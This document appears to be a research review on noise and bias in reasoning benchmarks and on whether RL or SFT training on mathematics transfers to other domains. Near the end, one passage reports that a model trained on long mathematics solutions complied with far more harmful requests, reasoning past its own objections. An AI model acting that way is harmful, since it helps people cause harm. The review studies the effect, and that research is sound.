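Yuan and colleagues ran four models in 12 hardware configurations at temperature zero. The 7-billion-parameter distilled model's AIME 2024 score had a standard deviation across configurations of 9.2 points with the common 16-bit number format BF16 and zero with 32-bit numbers. The two models without long reasoning chains varied by less than 2 points even in BF16, partly because rounding errors have fewer chances to change a token in a shorter answer.

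Averaging removes nearly all of this variation. With 64 answers sampled per question at a temperature of 0.7, the standard deviation across configurations was below 0.9 points for every model and number format. New random draws alone would produce differences of about that size for the distilled models, so changing the hardware has much the same effect as changing the seed.

Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computing clusters and found AIME 2024 scores up to 8 points apart for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 6 points apart for a 7-billion-parameter one. They attribute the gaps to hardware. But if each score averaged ten runs with a standard deviation of 6 points, the highest and lowest of five such averages would typically differ by 4 points by chance, and by more than 7 points about one time in 20. Chance alone could therefore explain the 6-point gap, and the 8-point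 gap is only weak evidence of a hardware effect.

In a more precise comparison on Diamond, Sun and colleagues split each model's calculations across two GPUs instead of one. The scores of the 16 models they tested this way each changed by at most 1.3 points.

### Shifts that averaging keeps

In most of their experiments, Sun and colleagues made A the correct answer to every Diamond question. GPQA's official data set doesn't fix the order of the options, but some open-source evaluation programs use this arrangement by default. The arrangement matters because many models tend to pick A, or whichever option comes first, when they are unsure.

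Suppose a model knows the answers to 60% of the questions and picks A on 40% of the others, instead of the 25% expected from random guessing. If the program shuffles the options, the model scores 70% on average. If the correct answer is always A, it scores 76% on average, and repeated passes will not remove the extra 6 points.

The team measured the effect by moving the correct answer to B, C or D and leaving everything else unchanged. Scores shifted by 1.1 to 12.4 points, and by more than 5 points for 12 of the 20 models. Scores were highest when every correct answer was at A, and this arrangement probably explains why the team's results for the four distilled models are higher than DeepSeek's own.

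| Parameters | Score with every answer at A | DeepSeek's published score | Difference | Shift when the answer moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 40.3 | 33.8 | 6.5 | 8.6 |
| 7 billion | 54.7 | 49.1 | 5.6 | 5.5 |
| 14 billion | 61.3 | 59.1 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| 32 billion | 67.4 | 62.1 | 5.3 | 6.1 |

The differences in the last two columns are similar for all four models, although other settings may also have contributed to them. The 64-pass averages in the second column have standard errors of only 0.3 to 0.4 points, but most of these averages are probably 5 or 6 points too high.

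The option letters also affect scores. For example, when the team kept the correct option first but relabelled the list B, A, C, D, scores shifted by 5 to 16 points.

A comparison can be misleading even when both models see the options in the same order, because models may favour A to different degrees. Moving the correct answer shifted the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model's score by 8.6 points. The scores of DeepScaleR and STILL-3, which other teams trained from that model by RL, shifted by 10.0 and 3.6 points. If every correct answer was at A, a method that weakened a model's preference for A could therefore appear to lower its science score by several points, and one that strengthened the preference could appear to raise it. Shuffling the options afresh for each answer solves the problem, since the preference then adds only random variation.

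Temperature can also shift scores. Hochlehnert and colleagues tried 11 temperatures from 0 to 1, and scores averaged over several seeds differed by up to 15 points. Higher temperatures generally gave better but less stable results. Changing top_p, which limits sampling to the most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen share, moved scores by up to 8 points.

They recommend using each model's best setting. This is fair to models that need different temperatures, but the highest of several noisy averages is likely to be inflated by luck. If all 11 temperatures were equally good and each had ten runs, the highest average would overstate the model's score by about 3 points on AIME and 1.6 points on Diamond. Choosing the temperature on a separate set of questions avoids this bias.

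The output limit is a simpler source of systematic error. If an evaluator stops a model before it states its final choice, the answer counts as wrong. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that lower limits clearly reduced the scores of all three models they tried. The limit can also distort a comparison when training changes answer length. If the limit is tight, a method that shortens answers can raise the score because more of them finish, even if the reasoning is no better.

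Companies that host models can impose such limits without telling the evaluator. Epoch AI ran several open models on Diamond through different hosting providers, averaging four runs and counting persistent errors as wrong answers. Every model's score varied between providers. Some providers returned empty or incomplete answers, some cut answers off at a lower limit than they advertised, and others refused requests because of high traffic. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens on Diamond, which ruled out several providers. Amazon's Bedrock service never received the instruction that sets how much this model should reason, so all three reasoning settings gave similar scores.

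The choice of provider can lower a model's score by more than a typical published gain. In *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies*, ndurner reports that Artificial Analysis found gpt-oss-120b scored 6.3 points lower on Diamond through Bedrock than through the leading provider, averaged over 16 runs, though later tests gave higher scores. Prediction noise can't plausibly explain a 6.3-point gap over that many runs.

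Prompt wording seems to matter less. Epoch AI compared four common evaluation programs and found that each used its own wording on Diamond, with default temperatures between 0 and 1. When it tried different prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The differences were not statistically significant, and runs with a single set-up varied by about as much. The prompt may still have an effect, since a test of 198 questions can easily miss a true difference of 3 points. More passes with the same model and questions could settle whether it does.

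In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) measured how prompt wording affects accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test like Diamond. Four wordings gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%, and prompt choice accounted for only 2.7% of the variance of the average score. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and the evaluation cut off many of the responses. Counting the cut-off responses as wrong would have raised the prompt's share of the variance to 70%. The main risk from prompt wording on tests like these is that the grader can't find the answer.

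Messing argues more broadly that the usual standard errors leave out variation from the choice of prompt and, where a language model does the grading, from the choice of that model. In applications to safety ratings and political ideology, these errors were 53% to 70% too small. Much of the missing variance in the safety example came from disagreement between the models that acted as judges, so those figures don't carry over to Diamond, where a simple program marks the answers.

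The argument about averaging does carry over. In a simulation based on matches between pairs of chatbot answers, with language models as judges, Messing calculated 95% intervals from the scores of one judge with one prompt. The target value was the average over three judges and five prompts. Only 78% of the intervals contained it in samples of 2,000 matches, fewer than in samples of 100, because the extra data had narrowed the intervals around the result for that one set-up. For Diamond, 64 answers to one prompt likewise measure how well a model does with that prompt. If other reasonable prompts would change the score by a point, the standard error of 0.4 points doesn't include that uncertainty.

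### The same 198 questions every time

Repeated runs reuse the same questions, so, as Wang points out, they can't reveal data noise however many there are. The 64-pass data show how much they miss. Subtracting the measured prediction variance from the total leaves a data noise of about 1.6 and 1.5 points for the two smaller models, and 2.7 and 2.5 points for the two larger ones. Averaging 64 passes brings prediction noise down to 0.3 or 0.4 points, but a claim about graduate-level science still carries the larger uncertainty. (When two models answer the same questions, part of it cancels.)

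Messing examined the leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 computer tasks. The published intervals account only for variation between repeated runs of those tasks, and they do not overlap for four of the 16 neighbouring pairs of models. When Messing also allowed for the choice of tasks and for the software that runs the models, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

*VeRA* (2026) turned the 198 Diamond questions into 871 variants, with language models checking the answers, and tested 16 models with five answers per question. The average score was 79.3% on the originals and 79.4% on the variants, but individual models' scores changed by up to 3.5 points. Kimi K2 Thinking rose from 79.9% to 83.4% and moved from eighth place to third. Prediction noise alone would seldom cause a change that large with five answers per question, so rewriting the questions probably affects some models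 more than others. However, the variants all derive from the same 198 questions, so they can't show how a model would do on new topics.

The detailed evidence on seeds and option order also comes from a narrow set of models. Most have between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, and many descend from DeepSeek's distilled models, so they may share biases such as favouring option A. Larger models may behave differently. In Abdin and colleagues' table, o3-mini has the smallest run-to-run variation on Diamond and the highest score on that test among the models they ran themselves. None of these experiments involved retraining the models, so they don't measure variation between training runs.

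## Controlled training experiments on transfer between domains

In a controlled transfer experiment, researchers train copies of one base model on a single subject and test them on others. The copies differ only in their training, so any score difference larger than the noise must come from that training. Comparisons of finished models are weaker evidence because their developers may have used any mixture of data.

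### The same mathematics questions, by RL and by SFT

Huan and colleagues first audited more than 20 published reasoning models. Those trained by RL mostly kept or improved their abilities outside mathematics, while those trained by SFT often lost some. But the models also differed in size, data and starting point, and the results on GPQA Diamond showed the opposite pattern. All nine SFT models scored higher than the models they started from, while two of the six RL models scored lower.

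To isolate the effect of the training method, the team then trained copies of Alibaba's base model Qwen3-14B-Base on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy was trained by RL, and another by SFT on solutions written by the larger Qwen3-32B in its thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering. The SFT run made one and a half passes over the data to be comparable to the 140 steps of RL.

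| Test | What it asks for | Base | SFT | RL | RL minus SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | mathematics | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 | +2.8 |
| AIME 2024 | mathematics | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 | +3.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 | +1.8 |
| HeadQA | medical examinations | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 | +5.4 |
| ACPBench | planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 | −3.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 | +18.7 |
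| IFEval | following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 | +27.7 |
| MC-TACO | common sense about time | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 | +35.8 |
| CoQA | questions about a passage | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 | +26.5 |
| HaluEval | spotting invented facts | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 | +38.4 |

RL raised the GPQA Diamond score by 15.1 points and SFT raised it by 13.3. Each score averages three answers per question. With the prediction variance of 1/6 used earlier, sampling alone gives the difference between two such scores a standard error of about 2.4 points. The RL gain is more than six times that. The gap between the methods is 1.8 points, which is less than one standard error and equivalent to under four questions. Even with 64 answers per question, Diamond could not reliably detect a true gap that small.

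The evidence favouring RL therefore comes from the other tests. On LiveCodeBench, SFT lowered the model's score, and the RL model scored almost 19 points higher than the SFT model. The gaps are even larger on the four tests at the bottom of the table, which Huan and colleagues call non-reasoning tasks.

It is less clear what those four gaps measure. HaluEval questions have yes-or-no answers, so random answers would score about 50%. A score of 2.3% most likely means that the grader could not read the answers, and the base and RL models also scored below 50%. The finished Qwen3-14B model, which Huan and colleagues also tested, scored 5.5% on HaluEval with its thinking mode on and 70.7% with it off. On CoQA, it scored 2.6% and 44.1%, respectively. Switching modes doesn't erase knowledge, so a model can fail these tests just by writing out its reasoning when the grader needs a short reply.

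Long answers can't be the whole explanation, though. A third copy, trained on solutions that Qwen3-32B wrote with thinking mode off, kept most of its MC-TACO score (66.1%) but scored only 3.3% on HaluEval.

Huan and colleagues attribute RL's advantage to how little it changes the model. They measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities to the next token and grows as those probabilities differ more. On IFEval prompts, the divergence from the base model was 0.019 after RL and 0.283 after SFT on the short solutions. In one example, the prompt asked for a resignation email with a title in a particular format. The RL model wrote the email, while the SFT model produced more than 3,000 repetitive tokens about what the instructions might mean.

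This is good evidence that RL preserved existing abilities, but not that it added new ones. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) also found that mathematics-only RL kept a more even mix of skills than SFT, but that "absolute gains outside the math domain remain limited".

### Recomputing the Transferability Index

To summarise transfer in one number, Huan and colleagues define a Transferability Index (TI). It starts from the relative gain on each test:

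relative gain = (score after training − score before)/score before

TI = 100 × (average relative gain outside mathematics)/(average relative gain in mathematics)

A TI of 50 means that the average relative gain outside mathematics was half the gain in mathematics. The team computes one TI for the non-reasoning tests and another for "other reasoning", which covers GPQA Diamond, LiveCodeBench, ACPBench and HeadQA.

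For the RL model, the relative gains on those four tests were 35%, 37%, 511% and 7%, an average of 148%. The average gain on four mathematics tests was 176%, so the TI is 100 × 148/176, or about 84, although the paper prints 79.6. The 511% gain, on ACPBench, accounts for 87% of the sum of the four gains. Without ACPBench, the TI falls to 15.

| Training | TI as printed | TI recomputed | TI without ACPBench |
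|---|---|---|---|
| RL | 79.6 | 83.9 | 15.0 |
| SFT, long solutions | 68.6 | 85.7 | −0.5 |
| SFT, short solutions | 741.5 | 741.5 | −24.9 |

The recomputed values reverse the printed order of the RL model and the model trained with SFT on long solutions. The printed 68.6 is also that SFT model's ACPBench score, so it may be a copying error. Some printed averages are also wrong. The RL model's four scores average 51.0%, not 60.0%, and the scores of the model trained on short solutions average 44.1%, not 45.2%.

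The ACPBench gain looks large because the baseline is low. The base model scored 10.7%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, probably because it was failing to state its choice properly. With a baseline of 25%, the same final result would give a TI of about 34.

Dividing by the gain in mathematics causes the opposite problem, since a small gain can inflate the TI. The model trained on short solutions has the highest TI, 741.5, because it barely improved in mathematics.

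Without ACPBench, RL still outperforms SFT, but mainly because of LiveCodeBench. On GPQA Diamond their relative gains were almost the same, 35% and 31%. Reporting each test's gain in points, with its standard error, would have shown this directly.

### The verdict on SFT depends on the recipe

Later training experiments are more favourable to SFT, as are the re-tests covered in the next section. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) returned to Qwen3-14B-Base and trained it on 20,480 mathematics problems with long solutions by Qwen3-32B. After one pass over the data, its GPQA Diamond score had risen only from 41.8% to 44.6% and its instruction-following had got worse, which agrees with the earlier findings. But after eight passes, the GPQA Diamond score reached 63.3%.

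The score first fell, to about 29% after 20 of the 640 training steps, while the average answer grew from 1,000 tokens to 23,000. The evaluation cut answers off at about 32,800 tokens, so many probably ended before the model stated a choice. Over the rest of the training, the average answer shrank to 9,000 tokens and the score recovered. A researcher who stopped early would have concluded that SFT on mathematics harms performance on science questions.

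Training repeatedly on a small set of problems worked better than training once on a larger set. With the number of steps and the batch size held fixed, eight passes over 2,500 problems gave 59.9% on Diamond, compared with 46.8% for one pass over 20,000 problems.

Ren and colleagues also ran RL on the same questions with the same number of updates. On GPQA Diamond, the SFT model scored 63.3% and the RL model 51.2%, whereas Huan and colleagues had found RL slightly ahead. But this RL run was weak even in mathematics, scoring 19.7% on AIME 2024, while Huan and colleagues' RL model, trained from the same base model, scored 55.7%. Ren and colleagues say that their comparison doesn't establish a general advantage for SFT, because the two methods used different amounts of computation and RL is sensitive to how the reward is designed.

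In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined what equal data would mean for reinforcement learning (RL) and supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on 12 non-mathematical tasks. RL samples eight answers to each question, whereas the usual SFT data set has one solution per question, so they built larger SFT sets in stages.

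| SFT data matched to RL by | Training examples | Result outside mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| number of questions | about 15,000 | clearly below RL |
| number of correct answers | about 39,000 | slightly below RL |
| all sampled answers, right and wrong | about 138,000 | about equal to RL |

When 90% of the largest set came from the RL-trained model and 10% from the stronger Qwen3-14B, SFT did better than RL. To explain the effect of size, the team had a language model label the solution methods in the data and found 138, many of them rare. Larger sets contained more of the rare ones. This fits the theory, described in the background section, that SFT strengthens only the strategies in its worked solutions.

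The result weakens the slogan that RL generalises and SFT memorises. It does not make RL unnecessary, because the best SFT data came mostly from a model already trained with RL. SFT on that data was therefore at least as much a way to copy RL's results as an alternative to RL.

The gains outside mathematics need the same check as the Transferability Index. RL raised the average over the 12 tasks from 33.8% to 43.8%. MMLU-Pro, ACPBench and BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of difficult language and logic problems) account for 7.9 of those 10 points. The untrained model scored 9.2% on MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options and guessing yields about 10%. After SFT on Qwen3-14B's solutions alone, it scored 1.1%. Scores that low suggest unreadable answers, so this average partly measures whether a model states its choice in the expected form.

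### How much of the gain needs long reasoning?

One comparison by Ren and colleagues helps separate reasoning from the habit of answering properly. They made a second version of their training set by deleting the long thinking part of each solution, leaving only the final step-by-step summary and the answer. Both versions contain the same questions and teach models to finish with an answer, but only the long version demonstrates trial, error and checking. The table gives the GPQA Diamond scores for four sizes of Qwen3 base model.

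| Parameters | Untrained | Short solutions | Long solutions | Long minus short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 14.3 | 27.1 | 9.4 | −17.7 |
| 4 billion | 14.6 | 38.2 | 37.9 | −0.3 |
| 8 billion | 37.5 | 45.1 | 48.5 | +3.4 |
| 14 billion | 41.8 | 48.3 | 63.3 | +15.0 |

The 4-billion-parameter model gained more than 23 points with long solutions and just as much with short ones, so long reasoning added nothing measurable to its final score. Much of the gain must come from its baseline, which was well below guessing, rather than from transfer between mathematics and science. The smallest model rose by 13 points with short solutions, to about the guessing level. With long solutions, it wrote 28,000 tokens per answer, often repeating the same reasoning.

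The 14-billion-parameter model, by contrast, gained about 6 or 7 points with the short solutions and another 15 with the long ones. This is the strongest evidence in these experiments that something about reasoning carries over from mathematics to science. The model seems to have carried over a way of working. Its training problems gave it no new chemistry to draw on, but it wrote nine times as much per science question as the untrained model, and its correct answers contained many phrases that indicate checking.

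### Which subjects gain from training elsewhere

The experiments described so far all used mathematics for training, but in the GURU study Cheng and colleagues varied the subject. They took 3,000 questions from each of six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, simulation (predicting what a program will output) and questions about tables. They used RL to train a separate copy of Qwen2.5-7B on each set and another copy on all six together, then repeated the experiment with a 32-billion-parameter model.

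Performance in mathematics, code and science improved readily with training on another domain. Logic, simulation and tables mostly improved only with training in the same domain, although the larger model showed some transfer to tables. Even in domains that benefited from training on others, scores rose less on harder tests such as AIME than on easier ones such as MATH500. Training on the mixture of domains worked about as well as training on the target domain.

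The team suggests that base models have already read a lot of mathematics, code and science, so RL on any subject can bring out what they learned, while unfamiliar tasks require new skills. This is plausible, but the team did not vary what the base model had read, and the domains that improved with training on other subjects may also differ from the rest in difficulty or answer format.

The measurements are also less precise than the published heat map makes them look. Its colours run from the lowest to the highest score in each column, so a spread of 3 points can look as large as one of 30. The science scores come from one answer to each of 200 questions from SuperGPQA, a broader graduate-level test, so the standard error is 3.2 points at an accuracy of 30%. The team also picked each model's best saved version by its average on the same tests. The broad contrast between domains is more credible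 than any single cell because it appears at both model sizes.

If almost any reasoning training improves performance on science questions, GPQA Diamond is a lenient test of generalisation. Experiments by Ren and colleagues on Qwen3-14B-Base support this.

| SFT data, with long solutions | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (base model) | 41.8 | 37.5 | 14.7 |
| mathematics | 63.3 | 55.1 | 66.0 |
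| code | 62.5 | 66.9 | 60.3 |
| Countdown | 53.0 | 43.8 | 41.7 |

Training on Countdown, an arithmetic game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, raised the science score by 11 points from 41.8%. One table in the paper gives the untrained model's score as 44.1%, which would reduce the gain to 9 points. The model trained on code and the one trained on mathematics scored within two questions of each other on science, but their scores on LiveCodeBench differed clearly.

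Finished models show the same pattern. Cheng and colleagues compared their 32-billion-parameter GURU model, trained on six domains including science, with Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model of the same size trained mainly on mathematics. Open-Reasoner-Zero scored higher on GPQA Diamond, 55.7% to 50.6%, but scored only 0.5% on logic-grid puzzles, compared with GURU's 45.2%. The puzzles give partial credit, so even a carelessly filled grid should earn more than 0.5%, and incorrectly formatted answers probably explain part of the gap. Still, a reader who saw only the GPQA Diamond scores would conclude that training on mathematics alone generalises at least as well as training on six domains.

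The effect of mathematics training can also depend on the difficulty of the problems. When Cheng and colleagues kept only the harder mathematics problems, the 7-billion-parameter model improved by 5.9 points on AIME 2024 but lost 9.2 points on HumanEval, a set of fairly easy programming problems. The loss is about 15 problems, too many for sampling alone to explain, though it comes from a single pair of training runs.

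### Transfer from puzzles, tools and conversation

Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Gym*, built more than 100 programs that generate puzzles and check the answers. Freshly generated puzzles can't have leaked into earlier training data, so leakage can't explain a high score. The team trained a 3-billion-parameter model with RL on one category of puzzle at a time and tested it on others. Scores rose in 13 of 16 combinations, some of which appear below.

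| Trained on | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| algorithms | algebra | 23.8 | 52.9 |
| algorithms | geometry | 0.8 | 23.2 |
| algebra | arithmetic | 29.6 | 46.1 |
| logic | cognition | 11.6 | 24.9 |
| games | algebra | 23.8 | 45.6 |
| logic | games | 8.4 | 7.6 |
| algebra | ARC (abstract grid patterns) | 6.5 | 4.2 |

Gains of 20 points or more are too large to be sampling noise, but the games row leaves it unclear what transferred. Training on games raised the score on an unseen game only from 0% to 3.3%, yet it raised the algebra score by almost 22 points. The model had hardly learned to play games, so it can't have been applying game skills to equations. It may have learned to work more carefully step by step, or just to use the required answer layout, which earned a reward of 0.2 on top of the 1.0 for a correct answer. Stojanovski and colleagues attribute part of the early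 rise in reward to layout.

The results on transfer within a category were even weaker evidence, because each of those tests had only 50 problems. The 2.0-point gain in cognition equals one problem.

Training on generated mathematics puzzles raised Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's score on MATH, an established mathematics test, by 9.7 points, or about ten standard errors, but raised the score of Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by only 1.1 points, or about one standard error. Both models gained only 0.5 points on GSM8K, another established test. The GSM8K prompt included eight worked examples and the MATH prompt had none, so part of Qwen's gain on MATH may again come from learning how to present an answer.

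Models can also transfer tool use learned in one domain to others. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, trained models on mathematics problems while letting them write and run Python code. The 7-billion-parameter model improved by 13.2 points on a test drawn from WebInstruct, a collection of questions from many subjects, and by 8.9 on TheoremQA, which asks for applications of scientific theorems. On GPQA Diamond it gained 3.2 points, from 32.4% to 35.6%. A smaller gain on Diamond would be expected if the model is transferring skill at calculation, since many Diamond questions require little of it. The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. The original model dropped to 28.5% when given the tool without training, and the gain measured from that score would be 7.1 points.

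The training questions need not have checkable answers. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that, in models without a thinking mode, RL on ordinary chat prompts, with a second model scoring the replies, raised mathematics and code scores nearly as much as RL on mathematics did. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues at Tencent, 2025) found that training on open-ended prompts alone rarely produced visible reasoning such as backtracking. The two findings are compatible because a score can rise without long reasoning. If chat training improves mathematics almost as much as mathematics training does, much of the gain in both cases must come from something both kinds of training share.

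In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026), models learned to carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. RL on two of the eight task categories gave worse overall results than RL on all eight, but much better results than SFT alone. All the categories share the same tools and command line, so this is fairly near transfer.

### What a good transfer experiment needs

Hou and colleagues reached a different conclusion when they changed what they matched, so using the same questions for each method isn't enough. An experiment should report the comparison at equal numbers of questions, of sampled answers and of computing steps, and should include SFT on solutions that don't come from a stronger teacher. Each method also needs enough training to reach its own plateau, because otherwise the experiment may only show which method learns faster.

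The target subject must also be missing from the training data. GPQA Diamond therefore cannot be used to test transfer in the models Zeng and colleagues trained, because their training set included more than 125,000 science and technology questions.

The base model needs a prompt it can follow, ideally with a few worked examples, and the researcher should count unreadable answers separately from wrong ones. A trained control, such as the short-solution models of Ren and colleagues, is better still because it shows how much improvement comes from learning to answer at all. Only the gain beyond that control is evidence about long reasoning. These precautions matter most for small models. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026), for example, trains Qwen3-4B-Base on Huan's 47,000 problems, the same model that scored 14.6% on Diamond untrained and 38.2% after training on short solutions.

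Target tasks should include some that are far from the training subject and that don't improve after just any reasoning training. Logic grids, program simulation and tables meet that condition better than graduate-level science does. Several targets are better than one if the paper reports each score, since one target with a low baseline can dominate an average. Experiments should also vary the training subject, because *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) found that how much training helps other domains differs sharply between source domains.

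Tests far from the training domain can also reveal unwanted transfer. After SFT on long mathematics solutions, the 14-billion-parameter model in Ren's study complied fully with 53.7% of harmful requests, up from 20.0%. After SFT on short versions of the solutions, it complied fully with 23.3%. The training problems contained nothing about harmful requests, so their subject matter doesn't explain the effect. In the examples the team examined, the model raised objections in its reasoning, then argued around them and complied.

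Finally, each recipe needs several training runs. Ren and colleagues trained their main SFT model with three random seeds, and the final GPQA Diamond scores averaged 63.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Across the eight saved versions they tested, the typical standard deviation was about 1.2 points. Sampling three answers per question would produce roughly that much variation without any retraining, so the choice of seed seems to matter little for this recipe. But three runs give only a rough estimate, and RL may vary more because each run generates its own training answers.

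Even with this modest variation, a standard deviation of 1.2 points per run, detecting a true gap of 1.8 points 80% of the time would take seven or eight training runs of each method. This estimate covers only the noise on these 198 questions. Extending the claim to other questions would require pairing the answers by question, as the section on statistical theory explains.

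## Independent re-evaluations of published scores

The team that reports a gain has usually trained the new model, chosen the test settings and measured the baseline itself. When outside researchers repeated such tests under one protocol, many gains shrank or disappeared, often because the baseline scored higher than the original paper had reported. Outside tests have more closely matched the final scores that large developers publish for their own models.

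### Published models under one protocol

Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested models that other teams had released, using the same software and the same type of rented GPU throughout. They used ten seeds on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, and three on MATH500 and two other mathematics tests. The largest group consists of models trained by RL from DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model.

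| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled model (starting point) | 28.7 | 22.3 | 71.5 | 84.9 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 | 21.3 | 75.0 | 85.1 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 | 22.7 | 73.0 | 84.1 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 | 24.7 | 69.2 | 84.2 |
| II-Thought | 32.0 | 24.0 | 79.5 | 86.6 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 | 24.0 | 72.5 | 86.6 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 | 27.0 | 78.8 | 87.9 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 | 76.2 | 87.8 |

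The team concluded that only DeepScaleR had improved robustly. It gained 8.3 points on AIME 2024 and 8.0 on AIME 2025, each more than three standard errors. The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests, but in the re-test the best of their three models gained 2.6 points on AIME 2024, less than one standard error.

This verdict seems too harsh on two of the other models. STILL-3's gain of 6.0 points on AIME 2024 is 2.6 standard errors, and FastCuRL's gain of 4.7 points on AIME 2025 is 2.3. The team dismissed such gains partly because they fall within the range of the starting model's single runs. That is a fair test of a paper that ran its model once, but an average over ten seeds varies only about a third as much as a single run. (These standard errors cover prediction noise only, and with this many comparisons one or two will look significant by luck.)

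RL gave larger gains to models that had not been through distillation. The next table includes RL models trained from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version with extra pre-training on mathematics. "Instruct" is Alibaba's own version, trained further to follow instructions. Minerva is a set of 272 university-level science and mathematics problems.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | Minerva |
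|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.7 | 8.7 | 64.3 | 17.3 |
| RL from it: LIMR | 30.7 | 7.8 | 76.5 | 34.9 |
| RL from it: Oat-Zero | 28.0 | 8.8 | 79.4 | 34.4 |
| Instruct version | 15.7 | 10.7 | 82.9 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.3 | 0.0 | 64.6 | 25.7 |
| RL from it: Open Reasoner Zero | 19.7 | 15.7 | 83.9 | 31.6 |
| Instruct version | 12.3 | 7.3 | 77.1 | 34.9 |
| SFT from Instruct: s1.1 | 19.0 | 21.0 | 80.8 | 37.5 |
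| SFT from Instruct: OpenThinker | 30.5 | 26.0 | 88.3 | 37.9 |
| SFT from Instruct: OpenThinker2 | 53.0 | 41.0 | 81.6 | 33.9 |

LIMR gained 10.0 points on AIME 2024 and lost 0.9 on AIME 2025, while Oat-Zero gained 7.3 on AIME 2024 and 0.1 on AIME 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret this as overfitting. The same pattern would appear if a team chose its settings or checkpoint by the AIME 2024 score.

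The evidence for overfitting is weaker than it looks from the averages, though, because the two contests contain different questions, so none of the data noise cancels out when a model's gains are compared. If a model's true gain varied from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.2, data noise alone would give the difference between its two gains a standard error of 5 points. LIMR's difference of 10.9 points would then be about 1.9 standard errors. Oat-Zero's similar result adds less evidence than it seems to, because it comes from the same 60 questions.

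### Why SFT came out ahead

Hochlehnert and colleagues also concluded that SFT generalises better than RL. This appears to contradict the controlled experiment by Huan and colleagues, in which SFT damaged abilities that RL preserved, but the two studies measured generalisation differently. Every test in the re-evaluation is mathematical or close to it, so "generalises" there means that a gain on AIME 2024 also appears on AIME 2025. A model can generalise in this sense and still get worse at following instructions or answering questions about a passage.

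The starting points also differ. Most of the SFT models began as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which scored only 12.3% on AIME 2024. The small RL models began as a distilled model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B after SFT on R1's answers, which had already raised its score from 11.3% to 28.7%. The comparison is therefore partly between a first round of reasoning training and a second.

The SFT models s1.1 and OpenThinker also had the advantage of learning from complete solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a far stronger model, whereas RL models learn only from scores on their own attempts. Output limits differed too. Models built on Qwen2.5-Math could write at most 4,096 tokens, while the others could write up to about 32,800.

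The SFT results in the table are also more mixed than the verdict implies. OpenThinker2 scored far higher than OpenThinker on both AIME contests but lower on MATH500 and Minerva, which Hochlehnert and colleagues attribute to overfitting. They write that the SFT models beat the Instruct version on every test, but OpenThinker2 scored a point below it on Minerva. They also describe Open Reasoner Zero as the one RL model that was consistently better, but it scored 3.3 points below the Instruct version on Minerva.

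### How a low baseline creates a gain

In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on RL and found that most had understated the model's score before training. In several cases, the untrained model, when tested properly, scored higher than the trained one. They argue that a gain is poor evidence of new reasoning ability if a better prompt or sampling setting gives the same improvement without training. Prabhu also helped lead the re-evaluation by Hochlehnert's team, so the two critiques are not fully independent.

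Prompt format can make the gain from reinforcement learning (RL) look larger than it is. A chat template (the markers that separate a user's message from the reply) may be unfamiliar to a base model. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found that the official template greatly lowered the MATH500 scores of Qwen's base models. RL with the template then raised the scores, but much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain only restored the score it had without a template.

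Answer extraction has a similar effect. If unreadable answers count as wrong, the score is the share of readable answers multiplied by the accuracy among them. A model that gives readable answers 80% of the time, and is right in 60% of those, scores 48%. If training makes every answer readable and accuracy stays at 60%, the score rises by 12 percentage points.

The software divides each token's score by the temperature, so training that doubled all the gaps between scores would have the same effect as halving the temperature. Suppose a solution has 20 critical tokens, and at each one the right token's score is 4 higher than that of its only rival. At a temperature of 1, the model chooses correctly 98.2% of the time at each token and gets all 20 right in 70% of attempts. At a temperature of 0.5, it gets all 20 right in 99% of attempts. An evaluation run only at a temperature of 1 could therefore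 show a gain of nearly 30 points from training that widened the gaps between scores without changing which tokens the model favours.

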